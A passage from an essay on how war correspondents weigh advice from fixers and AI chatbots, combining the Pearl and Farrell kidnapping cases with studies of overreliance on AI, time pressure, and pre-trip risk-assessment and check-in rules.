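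People were much less likely to resist wrong advice when all three AIs gave it. The table shows the two measures of appropriate reliance from the start of the report, for cases in which the person's first answer differed from the majority's:

| Task | Switched to right advice: unanimous / one dissent | Kept a right answer against wrong advice: unanimous / one dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% / 46% | 21% / 60% |
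| Reoffending | 54% / 31% | 42% / 75% |
| Dating | 59% / 37% | 32% / 65% |

A single dissenter made people more willing to trust themselves, both when they were right and when they were wrong.

Following a unanimous panel was often sensible in this experiment, because unanimous answers were usually correct. In the used-car experiment, agreement carried no information, but people followed it anyway. The tasks were too different to compare exactly, but together the results suggest that people respond to agreement itself and rarely ask what produced it. A second opinion can give a correspondent evidence about a road, but she has to judge whether it is independent of the first.

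Someone who wants to mislead her could exploit this. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that AI agents are easy to copy, so one person could create an artificial majority. Ten accounts in a travel forum that all call a road quiet may belong to one man who wants visitors to use it.

### Daniel Pearl in Karachi

Daniel Pearl, the Wall Street Journal's South Asia correspondent, asked at least two people about danger before militants kidnapped him in Karachi on January 23, 2002. He wanted to interview Sheikh Mubarak Ali Shah Gilani, a Pakistani religious leader. A newspaper had linked Gilani to Richard Reid, who had tried to blow up an airliner with a bomb in his shoe. The Pearl Project, a three-year investigation by Georgetown University students and two journalists, found that Gilani had not been Reid's facilitator (Center for Public Integrity, 2011), so Pearl was taking a risk for a story that was wrong.

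His fixer was Asif Farooqi, a Pakistani journalist he had met in December. Farooqi had no direct way to reach Gilani, so he asked a friend, who put him in touch with an intermediary, according to Fox News' *Pearl worried about Pakistani meeting assistant says*. A go-between who called himself Arif then arranged for them to meet a man who supposedly knew Gilani. Arif belonged to a militant group that had kidnapped Westerners before, according to Reel American History, a Lehigh University website.

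On January 11 Pearl and Farooqi met this man, who called himself Bashir, in a hotel in Rawalpindi. His real name was Ahmed Omar Saeed Sheikh, and the Pearl Project concluded that he masterminded the kidnapping. The News International's *What went wrong in Daniel Pearl’s case?* reports that Farooqi had never met him before and didn't know who he was. Farooqi knew far more about Pakistan than Pearl did, but all that either of them knew about Bashir came from Bashir and the people who had led them to him. The fixer could therefore hardly give Pearl a second opinion on whether Bashir was honest.

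Pearl phoned Farooqi on the day of the kidnapping to ask about the danger, and accounts of the answer differ. The News International reports that Farooqi told him to meet in a public place and leave his wife behind. Fox News reports that Farooqi said the meeting wasn't dangerous because Gilani was a public figure. Farooqi may have said all of this. The Fox News version comes from Farooqi's testimony at the trial, but reporters couldn't attend and relied on a defence lawyer's summary.

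If Farooqi did give that reason, it was about the wrong man. A well-known leader might hesitate to harm a guest, but Pearl was about to meet Bashir, whom neither he nor Farooqi could identify. Randall Bennett, the US security officer in Karachi, says in Dawn's *US officer tells how Daniel Pearl was murdered* that Gilani had no idea anyone was using his name. Comparing the reason with the plan would have shown that they concerned different men.

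Pearl had also asked Bennett whether he could interview Gilani at a madrassah, a religious school, as his fixer had suggested. Bennett says he told Pearl this was "definitely a no-go", because madrassahs were generally in dangerous areas and Pearl would be cut off from any help. Pearl had also been briefed on the usual precautions for reporters in Karachi, including never going alone and never accepting rides from strangers, according to Anson (2002), in *The Journalist and The Terrorist*.

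So Farooqi and Bennett, who had reached their views separately, both wanted the meeting to be in public. Pearl told Farooqi that it would be, and went to a restaurant near the Metropole Hotel for seven o'clock. Bennett says that the kidnappers had already changed the plan several times in two weeks. At 7:11 Bashir phoned and told Pearl that Gilani couldn't get away and was waiting at the madrassah, and that a car would take Pearl there and bring him back. Pearl got in, and his captors later killed him.

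Bennett didn't hear the call, and he gave this account years later, when a film about the case came out. In the taxi driver's version, a car pulled up for Pearl as soon as the taxi stopped. The defence argued that the driver was really a police officer, and the Pearl Project found that the authorities had knowingly used perjured testimony, so the details remain doubtful. In both versions, Pearl left a public place in a car belonging to people he couldn't identify.

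Farooqi's reassurance, as The News International reports it, applied only to a meeting in public, so it no longer applied once Bashir moved the meeting. Pearl had already asked Bennett about the madrassah, and Bennett had said no, so Pearl didn't need a new opinion about it.

Pearl could also have asked Jameel Yusuf for a second opinion that afternoon, when they met just before Pearl went to the restaurant. Yusuf had founded a citizens' group that worked with the Karachi police. Bennett says his team and this group had recovered three other kidnapped Americans in the same period. Yusuf therefore knew a good deal about kidnapping in the city, and he owed nothing to Bashir. The News International does not report that Pearl asked him about the meeting.

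### Should people always follow the better adviser?

If people can't tell an adviser's good advice from his bad advice, and he is right more often than they are, perhaps they should follow him every time. Unless they can pick out his mistakes, he will on average also be right more often than they are in the cases where they overrule him.

Mishra and colleagues' figures support this. Their participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of cases, rejecting right advice in 20.8% of all cases and wrong advice in 9.7%, so overriding introduced more than twice as many errors as it corrected. Participants were right about 64% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the AI.

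They did have some ability to discriminate, since they rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. It just wasn't enough. In a choice between two answers, when an adviser is right with probability *a*, overriding him improves accuracy only if:

$$\frac{\text{share of wrong advice rejected}}{\text{share of right advice rejected}} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

To do better than always following an adviser who is right 75% of the time, a person must reject wrong advice more than three times as readily as right advice. The participants rejected wrong advice only 1.4 times as readily. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, the ratio must exceed nine.

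A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Mishra and colleagues cite, found a similar problem. People working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. That is a demanding comparison, because a person using AI can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than they would without it. AI models have also improved a great deal since those experiments, so the argument for following them in such tasks is probably stronger now.

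But these experiments treat all errors as equally bad. Overpaying for a car and missing a bargain cost roughly the same, whereas a wrong reassurance about a road can cost far more than a wrong warning. With the 80% adviser, and a correspondent who considers the harm 50 times as bad as the story is good, the average effect of overriding him is:

| Base rate | Refusing a trip he calls safe | Making a trip he warns against |
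|---|---|---|
| 2% | Loses 0.7 of a story | Loses the equivalent of 2.8 stories |
| 20% | Gains the equivalent of 2 stories | Loses the equivalent of 24.5 stories |

The argument holds for warnings in both places, but for reassurances only in the safer one. In the more dangerous place, refusing every trip leads to far more errors than following the fixer's advice, but they do much less harm. The correspondent also doesn't need to tell his right reassurances from his wrong ones, because she acts on none of them.

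Averages are also less useful to someone who can't survive a bad result. In the safer place, each trip taken after reassurance carries a risk of about 0.5%, but over 100 such trips the chance of at least one disaster is about 40%. A news organisation with many correspondents may still benefit on average, but a correspondent who dies loses the rest of her career. If she expects that career to be long, she should count the lost years as part of the harm, which lowers the risk she can accept on any one trip.

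The experiments also leave out a common reason for overriding an adviser, which is that travellers often have information the adviser lacked. Mishra and colleagues' participants saw the same photographs and specifications that the AI had used, so they usually had no extra information when they disagreed with it. If a chatbot called the road safe last night and a traveller now sees smoke over the next village, she has reason to turn the car round even if she is no better than the chatbot at judging danger in general.

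## What time pressure does to deference

Checking an adviser takes time. A correspondent has to phone someone else, walk to the lorry park or wait until morning, and she often feels that she can't. Sometimes she is under deadline pressure from her work, such as a flight or a filing time, which she could ignore if she were willing to lose a story. At other times she is under hazard pressure, meaning that the danger itself makes her hurry, because gunmen may arrive while she is still asking questions.

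A correspondent under deadline pressure should usually check a reassurance before acting on it, but when the pressure comes from the danger itself, she should usually obey a warning at once and find out later whether it was right.

David Rohde admitted that he had gone to meet the Taliban commander "too quickly", the Harvard Gazette reports. He could have asked for another week without putting himself in danger, though he might have lost the interview. The extra time might have let him learn about the commander's ambush of American soldiers, if he could have found someone who knew about it.

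### When haste can be given up

A pause can be worth a great deal. Take the more dangerous place from the earlier example, where 20% of trips end badly, and suppose the correspondent can check with a second 80% adviser whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. She then goes only if both reassure her. With the harm still 50 times as bad as the story is good, her choices over 1,000 trips compare like this:

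| What she does after the first reassurance | Stories | Disasters | Net value in stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes at once | 640 | 40 | −1,360 |
| Checks, and the delay costs her nothing | 512 | 8 | +112 |
| Checks, and the delay ruins half the stories | 256 | 4 | +56 |
| Stays at the hotel | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Checking is the best choice here even if the delay ruins half her stories. Going at once is far worse than staying at the hotel, so a correspondent who really has no time to check should cancel the trip.

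In the safer place, where 2% of trips end badly, checking adds little. Going at once after each of the 788 reassurances is worth 584 stories, and checking first is worth 587 if the delay loses her no stories. If she loses more than about one story in 200 by checking, she does better to trust the first adviser and go. A rule of always stopping to check would waste much time in places where one good reassurance already brings the risk below her limit.

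Delay can also create a new danger. If she spends the afternoon making calls and then leaves anyway, she may have to drive after dark, which soldiers at Sibut reportedly warned the three Russians not to do. If checking leaves too little daylight for the drive, she should wait until morning.

Someone setting a trap can invent a deadline. If Daniel Pearl's kidnappers did change the plan by phone at the last minute, he would have had to question it on the pavement, when he seemed about to lose the interview. Honest sources are often in a hurry too, so haste alone is weak evidence of a trap. But an honest source can usually wait a day. A commander who wants publicity, for example, will probably still want it the next day. A kidnapper who has to wait must keep up the deception for longer.

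### When waiting is the danger

Now suppose she is already at the scene and someone tells her to leave. She can go at once, or stay a few minutes to find out whether the warning is true. If it is false, leaving at once costs her the rest of the story. If it is true, the danger may reach her while she checks. Leaving at once is better when:

$$k > \frac{c\,(1-h)}{h\,H}$$

Here *h* is the chance that the warning is right, and *k* is the chance that a real danger would reach her during the check. *H* is the harm and *c* is what she gives up by leaving, both measured in stories. With *H* at 50, the table gives the value of *k* above which she should leave without checking:

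| Chance that the warning is right | She would lose the whole story | She would lose the last tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 25% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.2% |

Even a warning that is probably false can justify leaving immediately, especially once the correspondent has most of what she came for. In the formula, the check always gives the right answer. Real checks are sometimes wrong, which usually makes them less worth waiting for.

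It also assumes that leaving is safe. If the road out carries a 1% risk, the loss from a false warning grows by half a story, and the 25% in the table rises to about 37%. If gunmen are firing on the road, she may be safer behind a wall than in the car.

A correspondent should normally ask a fixer for reasons she can check, but when danger leaves little time, she may have to act on his warning first. If he shouts at her to get into the car, she can ask why once it is moving. She should not accept a reassurance as quickly, so if one man tells her to run and another says the shots are only from a wedding, she should run.

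A chatbot is of little use to a correspondent who must react at once, because she would have to stop and type a question. It is more helpful when she has an hour before a deadline. She can use it to find out in a few seconds what kinds of attack have happened in a province, then use the rest of the hour to phone someone who lives there.

### Stephen Farrell and Sultan Munadi in Kunduz

In September 2009 Stephen Farrell of the New York Times and Sultan Munadi, an Afghan journalist who had first worked for the paper in 2002, faced both kinds of pressure within a day. American jets, on German orders, had bombed two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked in Kunduz province, in northern Afghanistan. The bombs killed scores of people, reportedly including villagers who had come to collect the fuel. Farrell and Munadi drove north from Kabul with a driver. Reporters from several other international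 news organisations were heading there too.

They arrived late on Friday, and Munadi gathered from the police that it wasn't safe to leave the highway for the site. They visited a hospital in the city of Kunduz instead and stayed the night, according to The Independent's *He died trying to save me, says Farrell*. That was a good way to handle the deadline. Farrell also wrote that drivers had checked the roads before the team left for Kunduz, The Christian Science Monitor's *Afghan group condemns 'double standard' in commando strike* reports.

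In PBS NewsHour's *New York Times Journalist's Rescue Raises Some Military Questions*, Farrell says he asked Munadi and the driver on Saturday morning whether they felt safe going to the site, and "they said it seemed all right". Daylight had made the road safer, but police had warned reporters in Kunduz that the Taliban controlled the village, according to WBUR's *NYT Reporter Freed; Afghan Aide Killed In Rescue* (2009). On the way, Munadi phoned an acquaintance in the village, who told him that people were angry.

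Farrell's question made it hard to tell who decided. He wanted the story and was in charge, so Munadi and the driver would have had to object to a plan he plainly favoured. He may have taken their agreement as a local judgement of the danger, while they may have assumed an experienced war reporter had already weighed it. Munadi's knowledge of the area may also have been out of date. He had left for Germany the year before for a master's degree and was home on holiday, and attacks in Kunduz had increased over that year.

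*British hostage is saved* (Sengupta, 2009) gives the fullest account of what happened next. The team set out at about 8:30 a.m. for the riverbank where the burnt tankers lay, roughly seven miles from the city. Farrell and Munadi began interviewing people. It was calm at first, but then a crowd gathered. The driver pointed out anxiously that some of the men seemed to be from Kandahar, the southern province where the Taliban began. An old man urged the journalists to leave for their own safety. Gunfire broke out nearby, and people shouted that the Taliban were coming.

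The driver saw nearly a dozen armed men running towards them and fled into a field. He was still catching his breath when Munadi phoned to say that the Taliban had captured him and Farrell.

Farrell didn't know how long they had spent at the river, only that it was "uncomfortably long". He stood by the decision to go there but feared, surely rightly, that they had stayed too long. After several interviews, another one usually adds little to a story, while each extra minute gives someone in the crowd more time to phone the Taliban. If staying another ten minutes carries a 1% risk, the interviews done in that time would have to be worth half a story to justify it, and few late interviews are worth that much.

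The old man had no obvious reason to lie, and by then the journalists would have lost little by leaving. But WBUR reports that the shooting began soon after he spoke, so they might not have escaped even if they had obeyed him at once. The driver's remark probably gave them a better chance, because he could see at that moment that men from far away were present, and a visitor could not.

Farrell's defence of the decision to go is weaker. The police warning named one village, so he needed evidence about that village to override it, and "it seemed all right" was little evidence. An army source was harsher, telling The Daily Telegraph that the number of warnings made one wonder whether he was worth rescuing. Press Gazette's *Max Hastings I would have said no to rescue bid for Farrell* replies that it is hard to imagine a more worthy story. The story's worth is a good reason to accept more risk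 than usual, but it doesn't reduce the risk.

The rescue also raised the question of whether there was time to wait. Local elders were pressing the Taliban to free the two men, and some Western officials said afterwards that British forces had been too hasty. But Afghan agents had learned that the captors planned to move the journalists to Pakistan, according to a New York Times report cited in CPJ's *Sultan Mohammed Munadi*. If the agents were right, the rescuers might have lost their only chance by waiting.

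British troops raided the house early on September 9. Munadi stepped forward shouting "Journalist!" and fell in a burst of gunfire, while Farrell dived into a ditch and survived. Farrell didn't know who had fired, and a British defence official could not rule out British soldiers. A British soldier and an Afghan woman also died. The troops left Munadi's body behind.

An official of an Afghan journalists' association said afterwards that Afghan reporters generally lacked the experience to make split-second judgements and needed more training, according to Expatica's *Backlash mounts over journalist rescue in Afghanistan*. But at the river, the driver raised the alarm first, and he escaped because he ran without waiting to discuss it.

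### What a countdown does to reliance

Laboratory studies of haste mostly create deadline pressure, by giving people less time for a task. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, did this with 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, with an AI system's estimate to consult. In each round they did half of the images under a 10-second countdown. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and often badly wrong on the rest.

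An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level needed for a common genetic test. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the experts moved across that threshold to agree with it. The change corrected a wrong estimate in 29 cases and made a right estimate wrong in 38, or about 7% of the 560. That share would be higher if only the cases in which the AI was wrong were counted.

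This happened equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times each. In those cases, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. But with so few cases and such widely scattered errors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The evidence is firmer that hurried experts gave the advice more weight. The average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a variant of the weight of advice that counts any move away from the first estimate, even one in the opposite direction from the advice, so careless guessing could raise it. A separate analysis that took direction into account also found that the AI's influence rose, from 0.41 to 0.48. Experts with more years in the job gave the advice less weight, about 0.06 less for each step up a four-step scale, which is roughly as much as the countdown added.

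The AI reduced the experts' average error, so relying on it more was not necessarily a mistake. When experts worked without the AI, the countdown raised their average error from 13.6 points to 15.3. When they worked with the AI, their average error was 11.7 points with no countdown and 12.2 with one. The AI may have helped most when the experts were in a hurry, though the study was too small to establish that.

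The experiment had no group that judged the images twice without AI. Since experts' judgments vary from one day to the next, some of the 67 changes would probably have happened without AI.

In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 40 experienced freelance developers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. The researchers recorded every step and estimated how many steps an average person would have needed without AI. The score is the share of those steps that the AI saved, so someone who took 11 steps for a job estimated to take 20 would score 0.45.

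The average score was 0.451 for developers with one hour and 0.308 for those with four. The hurried developers gave the AI larger parts of the job and reused more of its output directly. They did not report a higher mental load, and the share of AI-written code they kept was not clearly different. People in a hurry may therefore hand over more of their thinking without noticing.

These figures are weaker evidence about haste than they look, because Padmakumar and colleagues took it as established that time pressure increases reliance and used the experiment to test their score. If the score had been the same with and without time pressure, they would have judged it a bad measure. The figures also depend on estimates of the steps people would have taken without AI.

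Developers who relied more on AI generally understood their own code less well. A few relied on it heavily and still understood the result, because they had used it to learn about unfamiliar parts of the task. A correspondent with an hour to spare can learn in the same way by asking her fixer how he judges a crowd. If she has only five minutes, she is more likely to just ask him to get her to the river and back.

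### Why hurried people don't always rely more

Padmakumar and colleagues describe the evidence that haste increases reliance as robust, but Rosbach and colleagues describe it as mixed. Studies that support the link include Rice and Keller's *Automation Reliance Under Time Pressure* (2009) and a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, in which people predicting students' performance with AI found it harder to move away from the AI's answer when time was short. However, research on consumers' price judgements found that haste had no significant effect on how much a first figure influenced people's estimates.

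Rosbach and colleagues also cite Rieger and Manzey (2022) as having found less reliance under time pressure. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Rieger and Manzey had people search X-ray images of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds, with or without an automated aid. People using the aid mostly performed worse than the aid alone, and the shorter time limit did not improve their performance. Hurried people could have done better by leaving more of the decision to the aid than they did.

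The time it takes to check advice may explain part of the conflict. When checking takes as long as doing the whole task, a hurried person is likely to skip it and either accept the advice or ignore it. Advice that takes time to absorb is more tempting to ignore. The pathologists could read the AI's percentage at a glance, but someone who has to read a page of explanation has less time left to look at the evidence.

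The difficulty of the task probably matters too. A hurried person can go with her first impression when the task is easy, but when it is hard she may not have one worth trusting, so she accepts the adviser's judgment. A newcomer judging a roadblock is much closer to the hard case.

The order of advice and judgement also matters. When Rieger and Manzey showed the aid's advice before people inspected the image, time pressure harmed performance with or without the aid. When the advice came after the inspection, time pressure harmed performance only for people without the aid. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) also treats the phases of a decision separately. A correspondent with only ten minutes may do better to spend the first two forming her own view of the road before asking the fixer.

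People also differ in how much they rely on AI. Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision-Making under Time Pressure*, gave people logic puzzles with several kinds of AI help. Time pressure changed which kind was most useful, and people who tended to over-rely on AI used the help differently from those who didn't. An average across both groups can hide this difference, and studies with different mixes of the two may reach different results.

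All but the last of these points make a hurried correspondent in an unfamiliar place likely to rely more on her fixer. Checking is slow, she has little judgement of her own about the place, and he can say "it's fine" in a second. This is an inference from office and laboratory tasks, but it fits what Rohde said about himself.

### Following a robot through smoke

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) reports the best-known of the few experiments that resemble a stranger following a guide in danger. A robot led each participant to a meeting room, but for half of them it went into the wrong room first. While the participant was in the meeting room, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. Outside the room, the robot pointed to an exit that the participant hadn't used before. All 26 participants followed it, including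 those who had seen it get lost a few minutes earlier.

In a small follow-up, the robot pointed into a dark room with no visible way out, and most people did not leave by the door they had come in through. Some may have guessed that nobody would endanger them in a university building. In the main experiment, following the robot was fairly reasonable, since someone had apparently put it there to guide people and a person in smoke can't easily compare exits.

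Robinette, Howard and Wagner found a different result in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), in which people had to find their way out of a virtual maze and could choose to follow a robot. When the robot guided them badly in the first round, their stated trust fell by about half, and those who trusted it less were less likely to choose it again. The robot's failure may have mattered more to these players because they could think about the choice and faced no smoke. But the two experiments differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much of the contrast comes from the sense of danger.

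*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which a total of 558 people saw a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then had to identify one of the images as an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot gave its opinion, and they could change their minds. The robot's opinions were random, but when it disagreed with people, they reversed their decision in most cases, which made them considerably less accurate.

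The two experiments by Holbrook and colleagues differed in how human the robot seemed, but neither its physical presence nor its appearance mattered much. Neither experiment compared hurried people with unhurried ones, so they don't show what effect haste had. The participants had little information because the images went by so fast, and they didn't know that the robot had none. In that respect they resembled a newcomer asking a confident stranger about a road.

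Unlike the old man at the river, the robot in the smoke offered reassurance. Everyone had already obeyed the alarm and started to leave when the robot indicated which way was safe. If the robot had been wrong, the participants could have gone back the way they had come and avoided its mistake without losing any time.

None of these experiments put people in real danger, and they measured trust in an adviser participants had just met. A correspondent who has spent a week with her driver knows how he sounds when nothing is wrong, so she may understand an anxious remark from him faster than any explanation. Or she may have heard him worry every day and stopped listening. It is an open question whether spending days with an adviser makes people quicker or slower to obey a true warning. For someone in a crowd like the one in Kunduz, the answer may matter more than how a countdown affects trust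 in a stranger.

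## Rules agreed before the danger arises

A correspondent in a crowd has no time to work out how much risk she will accept or whose warning she will obey. If she settles both the night before, she can leave when her fixer shouts without having to decide again. News organisations prepare for such moments with a risk assessment, a written plan for a dangerous assignment. Researchers have tried similar measures on people who take advice from AI, by building pauses and limits into the advice.

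### A risk assessment, step by step

One template is the form in the *Journalist Security Guide*, which the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) developed from material by security experts at Human Rights Watch. The team first describes the assignment, the people who might attack them and the dangers of the place. They then write down who told them about these dangers and how out of date the information may be. CPJ recommends consulting a mix of journalists who have worked in the place, diplomatic advisories, human-rights reports and academic research. Listing the sources together also helps the team notice when several of them relied on the same person.

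The Rory Peck Trust, which supports freelance journalists, values current local knowledge highly, but its *Getting Started & Security Protocol* warns that people and organisations differ in how much risk they accept. An activist who says a road is safe may mean only that he would drive it himself, so it is better to ask him what he has seen there.

The next step is to set limits. The ACOS Alliance, a coalition of news organisations, freelance associations and press-freedom groups, advises editors and journalists in its *Assignment Safety Checklist* to discuss "risk tolerance and boundaries" with every member of the reporting team. If a fixer would accept a 5% risk and a client only 2%, they can then find this out before they leave. Few people think in percentages, so the limits will usually be practical, such as which roads to avoid and when to start for home.

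Conditions for turning back work best when anyone can see whether they have been met. RSF's *Keeping safe on assignment*, from Reporters Without Borders, gives several:

- If the fixer doesn't arrive for a meeting, wait for him or postpone. Don't go without him or hire a replacement at short notice.
- If an unexpected driver turns up, don't get into the car, even if that means losing the story.
- If the driver gives a secret signal agreed beforehand, stay away from the car.

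The first rule would have stopped the three Russians in Bangui, where nobody met them at the airport. The second resembles advice Daniel Pearl received in Karachi never to accept rides from strangers, but he got into the car anyway. A rule is easier to keep if breaking it requires someone else's agreement. If Pearl had promised to phone a colleague before any change of meeting place, the colleague, who had no interview to lose, would have heard the new plan.

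Some rules also need to state when they stop applying. RSF advises turning around at a suspicious checkpoint only while the car is out of sight and out of range. Once the guards have clearly seen the car, turning around makes it a target, and driving on slowly is safer.

Terry Anderson, a former Associated Press correspondent whom militants held in Beirut for nearly seven years, gave a simpler rule in CPJ's first safety guide: constantly weigh the benefits against the risks, and leave as soon as the balance feels uncomfortable. But the discomfort can come too late, or a journalist may ignore it to get one more interview. If Stephen Farrell's group had agreed in the car to stay no more than 20 minutes at the river in Kunduz, his driver could have reminded them of the limit.

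### Check-ins and false alarms

The team also agrees when to check in with a contact away from the danger. On CPJ's form, the usual rule is that the contact acts an hour after a missed check-in, or sooner on a risky stretch such as a border crossing. The contact needs to know in advance whom to call. Lyons (2018), in *How to craft a communications plan for high-risk reporting assignments*, recommends leaving all the emergency information at home with that person.

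Shelly Kittleson's missed check-in shows how much a check-in plan with a contact can matter, but such a plan can fail. The emergency number David Rohde left belonged to his kidnapper, so the contact should have at least one number for someone who had no part in arranging the meeting.

If a correspondent checks in every *T* hours and her contact waits *g* hours after a missed call before raising the alarm, the alarm comes at most *T* + *g* hours after she disappears, and on average *T*/2 + *g* hours after. Checking in every four hours with an hour's grace gives a maximum delay of five hours. Checking in every hour with half an hour's grace cuts that to an hour and a half.

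More frequent check-ins cause more false alarms. Suppose 5% of check-ins fail for harmless reasons, such as a flat battery, and aren't made before the grace period ends. With two check-ins in an eight-hour day, there would be at least one false alarm on about 10% of days. With eight, there would be at least one on about 34%. An editor who has rung the embassy for nothing several times may be slower to do it again, so it makes sense to check in often on the dangerous stretch and less often at the hotel.

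The first response to a missed call can be mild. Under the University of Oxford's *Guidance for supervisors on escalation and reporting procedures*, which covers students on fieldwork, the supervisor first tries the usual channel, in case the student has forgotten to call. The supervisor then turns to other ways of reaching the student, contacts in the country, and senior staff, moving faster if the risk is high. GISF's *Integrated Emergency Communications* (2026), guidance for aid organisations, likewise recommends setting up backup ways to stay in touch and making sure everyone knows when to raise concerns.

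### Who may call off the trip

Large news organisations require a manager's approval for dangerous assignments. According to RSF's *Best practices*, Reuters allowed nobody to take a potentially life-threatening assignment without the consent of a senior editor and a regional general manager. The BBC also required management approval, but its staff could refuse high-risk work without penalty.

Extending that right to everyone in the car has a cost that depends on the place. Suppose three people each judge as well as the 80% adviser from the earlier examples, their mistakes are unrelated, and any of them can cancel. As before, one disaster is as bad as losing 50 stories. The net value of 1,000 possible trips is then:

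| Base rate | One person decides | Any of three can cancel |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 584 stories | 494 stories |
| 20% | −1,360 stories | 330 stories |

Giving each of three people a veto means cancelling some safe trips in the safer place, but in the more dangerous one it makes a terrible policy worthwhile. The benefit would be much smaller if all three got their news from the same source.

A veto also does little good if using it costs someone a week's income. Under the ACOS Alliance's checklist, the editor and journalist agree beforehand what the outlet will do if safety concerns stop the assignment. A freelancer paid only for a finished story has the same reason to keep going as a fixer paid only for the trip.

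### How well these plans work

Hardly anyone has tested whether risk assessments keep journalists safer. Grant (2021), who had worked on security for the BBC and CNN, studied them in his doctoral thesis, *Reporting Safely*, and found no earlier academic research on their effectiveness in conflict zones. He surveyed 72 people who had deployed for news organisations, and three quarters considered their organisation's process fit for purpose. But half of the 72 were security advisers, who may think well of procedures they help to run.

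About a quarter of the respondents, including nine of the security advisers, had not completed their organisation's risk assessment before deploying. Only half said that everyone on the wider team had contributed to the assessment, including the fixers, who are the most likely to notice that the road has changed.

Joel Simon, a former head of CPJ, strongly supports risk assessments, but he writes in CJR's *Risk assessments can make journalism safer* (2023) that many journalists treated long forms as bureaucracy and put them in a drawer. He describes a lighter approach at the New York Times, where the head of security wants every assignment to begin with a short conversation about risk between the editor and the reporters.

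Safety courses have a similar gap in evidence. *Journalist safety trainings* reports that 247 journalists were highly satisfied with theirs, but that little is known about whether the courses work.

The rules about fixers, cars and check-ins rest mainly on experience, which is a reason to prefer cheap rules and those whose reasoning is easy to understand. Most newsrooms have too few disasters to learn from their own, but they can test parts of a plan. For example, a reporter could miss a check-in on purpose while someone times how long the desk takes to reach her contacts.

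### Making people think before they accept AI advice

Measures for users of AI have had more testing. Cognitive forcing functions make users stop and think before accepting an answer, for example by asking for their own judgement first. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues trace the idea to medicine and aviation. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that these functions reduced over-reliance on AI more than explanations did, but people tended to find the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

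Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research suggesting that forcing can even worsen automation bias.

Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before judging a draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to say what would change if a key step were different, a third answered both kinds of question, and a fourth answered none. People missed fewer errors after the assumption questions than after the what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from the people who had no questions.

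Even this modest result is uncertain. The assumption questions were associated with the most accurate feedback in the raw figures, but with the least accurate in an analysis that adjusts for individual differences. The two can't easily both be right, and the scoring may be reversed in one of them.

Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, although those who answered them missed the most errors. Journalists' satisfaction with their forms and courses may be an equally poor measure of whether the forms and courses work.

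Travellers can still easily borrow the question about assumptions. If a chatbot calls a road safe, a traveller can ask it what would have to be true for that to be right. If the answer is that the checkpoint hasn't moved since Tuesday, she can ask the fixer whether it has.

A correspondent who writes down her own judgement before asking her fixer can see how far the advice moves her. But if she is new to the place, she may cling to her guess when a well-informed fixer disagrees. She can reduce that risk by also writing down what the guess is based on, which will often be very little.

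### Advice that adapts to trust

People can stop noticing a constant prompt to be careful, so Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested an AI that intervened only when a user trusted it too little or too much. Lay people answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms. For each of 30 decisions, participants answered alone, saw the AI's advice, answered again, learned the right answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

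Trust in the AI strongly predicted what people did next. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. The table shows what happened when the AI responded to these trust ratings. The ranges cover three versions of the experiment, and the last two rows come from the science questions alone.

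| User's trust | What the AI did | Result at those moments |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or lower | Gave reasons for its answer | Under-reliance fell by 13–31%, accuracy rose by 10–19% |
| 9 or 10 | Gave reasons why its answer might be wrong | Over-reliance fell by 10–23%, accuracy rose by 8–20% |
| 9 or 10 | Made the user wait 10 seconds | Over-reliance fell, accuracy rose |
| 4 or lower | Showed a message for 10 seconds that it was thinking | No clear improvement |

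Showing the same reasons every time worked less well. In one version, always showing supporting reasons led people with low trust to reject more correct advice. In another, always showing reasons for doubt left people with high trust worse off than showing none.

Each group had only 20 or 30 people, and everyone learned after each decision whether the AI had been right, which a traveller seldom learns. The AI also relied on people to report their trust, because Srinivasan and Thomason could not estimate it well from behaviour alone. A correspondent can monitor her own trust, and if she notices that she has stopped questioning her chatbot or her fixer, it is time to ask for the best reasons not to go.

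A 10-second wait is harmless at the hotel but could be disastrous in a crowd, so the pause should come during planning, before anyone gets into the car.

### An adviser that declines to answer

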